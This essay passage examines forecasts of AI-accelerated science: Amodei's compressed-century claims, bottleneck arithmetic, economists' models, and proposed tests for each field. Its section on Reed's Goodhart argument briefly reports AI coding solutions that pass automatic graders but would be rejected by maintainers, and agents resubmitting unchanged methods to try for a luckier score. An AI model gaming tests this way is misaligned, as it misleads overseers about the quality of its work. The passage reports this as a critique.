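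A need for legitimacy would not keep many scientists in work. A country needs only a few people to set its research budget, and most of them don't have to be scientists. Approval also means little if the person giving it can't judge the work. The five physicists who checked the formal statement of the Yang–Mills problem could do so only because they had spent years studying the subject.

### Where new scientists would come from

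People usually get that training by doing the work that AI is now taking over. A doctoral student writes analysis code, cleans data and repeats failed experiments, and after a few years can tell when a result looks wrong. Much of this knowledge never gets into papers. Google DeepMind describes scientists writing some of it down as instructions for their agents, which helps the agents but leaves students with less practice.

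Politis' *Τα επιστημονικά επαγγέλματα που απειλεί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, σύμφωνα με το Nature* summarises Nature's interviews with more than 40 researchers who use AI. Many reported falling demand for people who write code or do basic data analysis. Hannah Wayment-Steele, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that five years ago a researcher who programs would have been extremely useful in her new laboratory, but that she no longer sees the need for one. Nanshu Lu, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said laboratories there had become more cautious about hiring graduate assistants and postdoctoral researchers because of both uncertain funding and AI.

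Her colleague Claus Wilke warned that a laboratory might get more research for its money for a while, followed by long-term decline. Each laboratory saves money by hiring fewer students, but the resulting shortage of experienced scientists comes later and affects everyone. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 might run a laboratory in the late 2030s, so a university that cut its intake now would not notice the missing lab heads for more than a decade.

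In the Sapio survey, 47% of scientists worried that AI would reduce opportunities for people at the start of their careers, while 17% worried about their own jobs. Buntz reports worries and anecdotes, but doesn't measure whether young scientists have become less skilled. Demand for human scientists could also rise in some fields. An essay in The Transmitter compares the situation to the textile industry after the 1760s, when machines took over spinning. Cheap yarn gave hand-loom weavers several decades of good business, until power looms replaced them too. Mathematicians might be replaced early, like the spinners, while experimental biologists, like the weavers, might have years of high demand for their manual work before robots can do it. The essay doesn't try to predict how long that demand would last, and gives a range from 30 weeks to 30 years.

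Google DeepMind suggests that graduate courses include periods without AI agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Exercises of this kind would be fairly cheap, but an employer who can get an analysis from an agent in minutes has little reason to pay a student to spend a month on it. Funders would probably have to pay for this training separately from research.

If AI soon surpasses people at every part of research, a shortage of trained scientists won't reduce the number of discoveries, though it will leave fewer people able to understand or question them. If AI stalls at the level of a capable assistant, laboratories will need experienced scientists in the 2030s and won't be able to train them quickly. Universities have to decide how many students to train before they know which will happen. Training too many would waste money and some people's time, but a shortage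 could take a generation to correct.

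## What the limits on experiments mean for forecasts

Forecasters disagree by decades about how fast AI will speed up research, partly because they are forecasting different things. Some forecast when machines will be able to do AI R&D, the work of the people who build AI. Others forecast progress in science as a whole, such as when machines will cure diseases or find new physics. An experiment in AI R&D runs on computers and can finish in half an hour, so an accurate forecast for AI R&D may be a poor guide to a field whose experiments need patients.

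### From better AI to better science

People often use forecasts about AI R&D to support forecasts about everything else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) collects examples. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that perhaps nothing is as significant as being able to use AI to speed up AI research. The scenario *AI 2027* forecasts systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task within a year of fully automated coding. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes the most extreme version, in which technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or even days.

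A field advances only as fast as its experiments allow, even when the reasoning in it is excellent. So even if AI quickly becomes much more capable once it does all the research on AI, and can then reason better than people in every other field, it doesn't follow that those fields will advance about as quickly as AI did.

Reed includes Amodei among those who argue this way, but that does not fairly describe the essay where Amodei first made his forecast about biology. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will come to limit progress. He sounded closer to Reed's description in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026. He said that once AI models are building the next models "and building everything else",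 the whole economy will go at roughly the same pace.

### Amodei's compressed century

In October 2024, Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

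He doesn't think intelligence can do everything, and lists five things that limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
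- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He is optimistic about biology because he thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of its progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, many of the projects are cheap, and somebody could often have made the discovery years earlier. He concludes that a shortage of ingenuity limits progress, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

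Dario Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which only partly supports his view that more ingenuity would have brought such discoveries sooner. Biologists had known about the repeats in bacterial DNA since the 1980s, and he says it took another 25 years for anyone to realise they could be used to edit genes. But researchers first had to sequence enough viruses to see that the DNA between the repeats came from them, show by experiment that the repeats protect bacteria from infection, and find the molecules that do the cutting. A brilliant biologist reading about the repeats in 1987 couldn't have skipped all of these steps. Some scientists make discovery after discovery, but it is hard to tell whether this is because they are more ingenious or because early success brought them money and good students.

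Some of his predictions go beyond a compressed century. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and suggests that AI could reduce both deaths and new cases by 95% or more. At that rate, death rates would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take 148 years.

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) puts more weight than Amodei does on human imperfections and on legal and institutional constraints. These could slow medical progress a great deal even if every experiment were quick.

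### What a tenfold speed-up requires

By Amdahl's law, if a share r of the time research takes today cannot be shortened and everything else becomes instant, research becomes 1/r times as fast. For Amodei to be right about a tenfold speed-up, r can be at most 10%, and it must be lower if the rest of the work takes any time.

Amodei's forecast ranges from 50 years of progress in ten years, a fivefold speedup, to 100 years of progress in five, a twentyfold speedup. For each case, the table gives the largest share of present research time that could stay at its current speed.

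| How much faster everything else becomes | Fivefold | Tenfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 100 times | 19.2% | 9.1% | 4.0% |
| Instant | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Biomedical research is a long way from this. In the projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues asked about, 20 of 72 months (28%) were not cognitive work. For new drugs, trials and regulatory review take about 10.5 of 16 years (66%).

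However, the calculation is about how long a project takes, while Amodei's forecast is mostly about how many discoveries biologists make. If ten times as many teams worked on unrelated problems, they could make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each discovery took as long as it does now. He thinks many, perhaps most, important discoveries are independent in this way. This is why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

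The 10% limit still applies to discoveries that depend on one another. Suppose the longest chain in a century of biology is eight discoveries, each of which needs the one before and takes 12.5 years. To fit the chain into ten years, each discovery would have to take 15 months. If each includes two years of experiments that nobody can shorten, the chain takes at least 16 years, however many AI researchers work on it. Nobody knows how long the real chains are, so the forecast could be right about most of biology but wrong about the parts that depend on the longest chains.

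### Changing the process

The share of a project's time that is hard to speed up depends on how scientists do the research, which they can change. Suppose a project to find a drug against ageing takes ten years: four of reading, planning and analysis, three of ordinary laboratory work, and three of waiting to see how long treated mice live.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 |
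| AI does the thinking instantly | 6 years | 1.7 |
| A blood test after three months also replaces the wait for mice to die | 3.25 years | 3.1 |
| Robots also cut the laboratory work to six months | 9 months | 13 |

The redesign cuts the part that AI's thinking couldn't shorten from 60% of the original ten years to 7.5%, which is short enough to allow a tenfold speed-up.

The blood test accounts for much of the gain, but researchers would first have to check it, like any surrogate, against how long the mice live. The first project would therefore save no time on this step, while later ones would save nearly three years each. Amodei thinks a reliable measure of ageing may be the most important thing the field needs. He also admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without yet knowing it.

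Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) lists ways regulators could redesign trials. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies don't have to test it on several species, or choose doses more accurately, so that trials can compare fewer of them. The paper also mentions simulated control groups and new surrogate endpoints, though only the surrogates would do much to shorten the wait for a slow disease to progress. It proposes that agencies decide now what evidence they would need before accepting such methods, which would at least prevent a second delay after the methods start to work.

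Amodei also expects very effective drugs to get through trials faster, and points to the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months. He thinks his forecast is compatible with trials taking about a year per drug. But Covid-19 trials, such as those of baricitinib, produced results quickly. An Alzheimer's drug could take much longer to test, because it might have to start working ten years before any symptoms appear.

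### What Amodei has said since

Amodei told Patel that he was 90% confident of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR". He is almost certain that AI will manage those too, but his forecast for biology depends on discoveries like CRISPR, so it depends on the abilities he is least sure about.

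He also worries more about regulation now. In his policy essay, he writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline and that, without reform, AI will produce more candidates than the system can handle. Many scientists already report a similar problem, with a growing queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

In September, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but he called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By his own account, a shortage of ingenuity limits medical progress, so the delay would do patients real harm, which he thinks is worth accepting. The harm would be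 small if trials were already the limit.

He made his latest and boldest forecast in a video for investors released on November 10, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past* reports that the video was part of the campaign for Anthropic's share sale, which would be worth about $64 billion at the top of its price range. The 2024 essay was more careful, warning that some rare cancers might persist and that damage from existing Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

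The decade in the new statement also starts immediately, with the video, and ends in November 2036. If trials and review take the average of 10.5 years, a drug approved by then would have had to start its first trial by May 2026. With Amodei's seven to eight years, it could start as late as about 2029. So the prediction can come true only if most of the necessary drugs are discovered very soon or trials become much shorter.

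Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such predictions "complete BS", according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*. He said that of around 50 AI companies evaluated across 10,000 compounds, none had independently produced a working drug. This is a fair criticism of AI companies' results so far, but it applies less to systems much better than the ones they used. The word "independently" also excludes drugs like zasocitinib, which people designed with the help of software.

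### The case for a fast acceleration

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse argued in a 2025 paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Their argument covers technology in general and starts from the growth of AI labour. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the AI labour that the world's chips can supply grows about 25-fold a year.

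A rough calculation shows why this difference matters. New ideas have been getting harder to find, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Suppose a century of ordinary progress requires research effort to grow by 4% a year, or about 50-fold, and that doubling the effort always doubles the pace. Fitting that century into a decade would take ten times as much effort at every stage, ending at about 500 times today's level. If AI labour equalled human research effort and then grew 25-fold a year, it would pass that level within two years.

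A shortage of researchers probably won't prevent a century of progress in a decade if AI can do their work. The forecast's weak point is its assumption that more effort will keep producing more progress when laboratories, patients and instruments don't grow at the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect experiments to hold some fields back, but think AI could compensate by designing better experiments and using more simulations. Economists who model AI research disagree about how far labour can compensate for a shortage of computing power, and there are no good estimates for laboratory animals such as mice.

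The economist Noah Smith makes a similar case in an October 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion. He adds that expanding the human research workforce lowers its quality, because the most able people tend to become researchers first. He cites a study by Ekerdt and Wu, which found that this had lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37% to 53%. By contrast, the thousandth copy of an AI is as good as the first. AI also doesn't need decades of training to reach the frontier of a field, and it can combine methods from more fields than one person has time to learn.

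In an example Smith gives from OpenAI, thousands of agents each took one gene that researchers had disrupted in mouse brains, analysed how the cells responded and searched the literature for an explanation. OpenAI's team estimated that people doing this one gene at a time would have needed months to a year. The agents reproduced findings from human analyses and suggested new ones, which now need testing in experiments.

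Smith's claim that AI will basically eliminate the "theory bottleneck" is less persuasive than it sounds because, as he says himself, the theory part of the cycle is typically short. Watson and Crick took about a year to work out the shape of DNA once the necessary data existed. If gathering the data had taken four years, doing their part instantly would have made the whole discovery only 1.25 times as fast. Smith also accepts that people may still be needed for open-ended conceptual thinking. He would bet against this lasting much longer, but says it "might be true for a long time".

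The nearest forecast dates are for AI R&D. In October 2025, Altman set OpenAI the goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. To estimate when AI will be able to do longer projects, forecasters often extend a trend from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a person and estimates the length of software task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. METR reported in March 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in its most recent data. Going from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 4.4 doublings. That would take about two and a half years at the slower rate and a year and a half at the faster one.

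Even if these dates are all correct, they don't predict when a drug will work, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success.

### The case for a slow one

The economist Benjamin Jones argues that research consists of many tasks, and that the ones AI can't improve will come to determine the pace. He developed the idea with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones in a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth, and applied it to research and development in 2025.

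The arithmetic is an extension of Amdahl's law. If a project has n tasks that take equal time and follow one another, and the tasks become k₁, k₂ and so on times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

S = n / (1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/kₙ)

Suppose a project consists of ten equally long tasks, done one after another, and AI makes nine of them 1,000 times as fast but can't help with the tenth. The average task is now about 900 times as fast, but the project is only 9.9 times as fast. Making the nine tasks a million times as fast would raise the project's speedup to almost 10, while doubling the speed of the tenth would raise it to nearly 20.

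Jones's framework is a good reason not to infer rapid progress in science from dramatic progress on a few tasks. But it doesn't show that the overall speed-up will be small, since a speed-up of 9.9 times is almost exactly what Amodei predicts. People who accept the framework can still disagree about whether the tasks that are hard to speed up make up 10% of research or 60%.

The framework also measures speed and ignores quality. Agrawal and colleagues instead multiply together a research team's productivity in four stages: choosing questions, having ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. In their model, a team that becomes twice as good at choosing questions gets twice the results from the same number of tests, and these gains have no ceiling. Both models describe something real. Better drug candidates would double approvals without making any trial shorter. But poor performance in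 one stage still lowers the team's total output when the stages are multiplied, which is why Agrawal and colleagues also write about bottlenecks.

Agrawal and colleagues aim for a middle position between Amodei and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu's figure is weak evidence against fast scientific progress because he left such progress out of his calculation, saying that large-scale advances of that kind seemed unlikely within ten years. Agrawal and colleagues would call a doubling of long-term economic growth, from 2% to 4% a year, transformational. Fitting a century of 2% growth into a decade would require growth of 22% a year.

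Reed has a different objection, which would apply even if experiments were instant. He thinks AI gets good at whatever it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let it practise most things. Code is an exception, because the internet contains enormous amounts of the finished product. For most other work, it contains only descriptions and advice. He says Claude isn't great at the card game Dominion, although there is plenty of strategy advice for it online. He compares training a language model for most jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

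Reed doesn't think simulations would solve this, because an AI that improves itself inside a data centre can measure its progress only with its own tests. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that pass the automatic grader of a popular coding test. The agents described earlier did something similar when they resubmitted unchanged methods to try for a luckier score. Reed concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields only through slow and expensive use in the real world.

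Reed's argument works better for business than for science. He thinks nobody can simulate a market because people's preferences don't exist as data until they act on them. This doesn't apply to cells and crystals, and a closed-loop laboratory can produce new practice problems every day. But it can produce them only as fast as it can run experiments. If Reed is right that AI needs practice in each field, slow experiments would delay both the results and the AI's training.

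Expert panels are also more cautious than AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In a survey published in November 2025, it asked its panel which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. In the fastest, AI could do years of research in days or weeks and develop new cancer cures on its own. In the slowest, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. The average expert thought 23% of the panel would end up choosing the fastest scenario and 28% the slowest.

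### How earlier forecasts fared

The same institute's panels have underestimated AI before. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. An OpenAI model reached it in July 2025. In a later survey, most experts thought AI wouldn't match a team of top virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. An OpenAI model did so in April 2025. That result is also a problem for Reed's argument, because the model had never practised in a laboratory, although a written test doesn't show that it could make an experiment work.

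OpenAI met its own deadline for a research intern, by its own definition and measurements. Amodei's record is harder to judge. In March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some other places, and that people had misunderstood him to mean that 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary. But Anthropic reported that in May 2026, more than a year after the prediction, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. The two figures may measure different things. Either way, he is right that the share of code written by AI is a weak measure of how much AI speeds up the work.

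Other forecasts were too early by decades. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. The theorem prediction came true in 1996, when a program proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, or in 2026 if the theorem has to be as important as the recent ones. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. AI became very good at reading many of those scans, but hospitals were still short of radiologists nine years later. NDTV Profit also cites the American "war on cancer" of the 1970s as a reason for caution, since it raised hopes but did not lead to a definitive cure.

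In these examples, sceptics did worst on tests with quick, clear answers, and optimists did worst when the outcome depended on patients and hospitals. That is consistent with slow feedback holding AI back. But a handful of well-known forecasts isn't a fair sample, because people remember the ones that were badly wrong. The forecasts about medicine also date from when AI was far weaker, and there hasn't yet been time to see what current systems can do in a full-length trial.

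### What would show that a forecast was wrong

Forecasts about medicine need an early test, since waiting until 2036 would be too late to help anyone plan. The Phase 2 success rate is a good candidate because most hypotheses about disease fail in that phase. The ten AI-discovered drugs counted earlier were too few to show whether AI improves the rate. If 50 such drugs completed Phase 2 at the ordinary rate of 28.9%, about 14 would succeed, and chance would typically move this by about three. If AI had doubled the rate, about 29 would succeed, far more than chance could plausibly explain.

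The table lists similar suggested tests for each kind of research. The fast forecast is a tenfold acceleration, and the slow one is little change.

| Kind of research | What limits it most | Whether machines can relax the limit | A fast forecast is wrong if | A slow forecast is wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Time to read and understand results | Largely, for checking; less so for human understanding | AI rarely solves problems without an approach that people had already developed | AI poses questions and develops theories that mathematicians go on to use |
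| Machine learning | Computing power, and judging open-ended results | Partly, with more chips and more informative small tests | Methods that work on small models keep failing on large ones | A laboratory with far more agents but the same chips progresses many times faster |
| Protein structures | Measurements of unfamiliar or moving proteins | Partly; predictions make many measurements easier | Programs still miss the effects of mutations in blind tests | Programs predict those effects and changes of shape without new kinds of data |
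| Robotic laboratories | Converting questions into standard tests, and faults | Yes, for cheap and repeatable tests | Robots attempt ten times as many experiments but confirm few more claims | Confirmed claims rise tenfold and outside scientists agree with them |
| New medicines | Patients, and the time a disease takes to change | Partly, with better targets and reliable surrogates | AI-discovered drugs keep succeeding in Phase 2 at the ordinary rate | That rate doubles, or drugs for slow diseases routinely win approval within three years of their first trial |
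| Dark matter | Exposure, background and the size of detectors | Slightly, with better designs and analysis | Better analysis and designs improve limits no faster than larger detectors already did | AI finds a signal in existing data that a second detector confirms |
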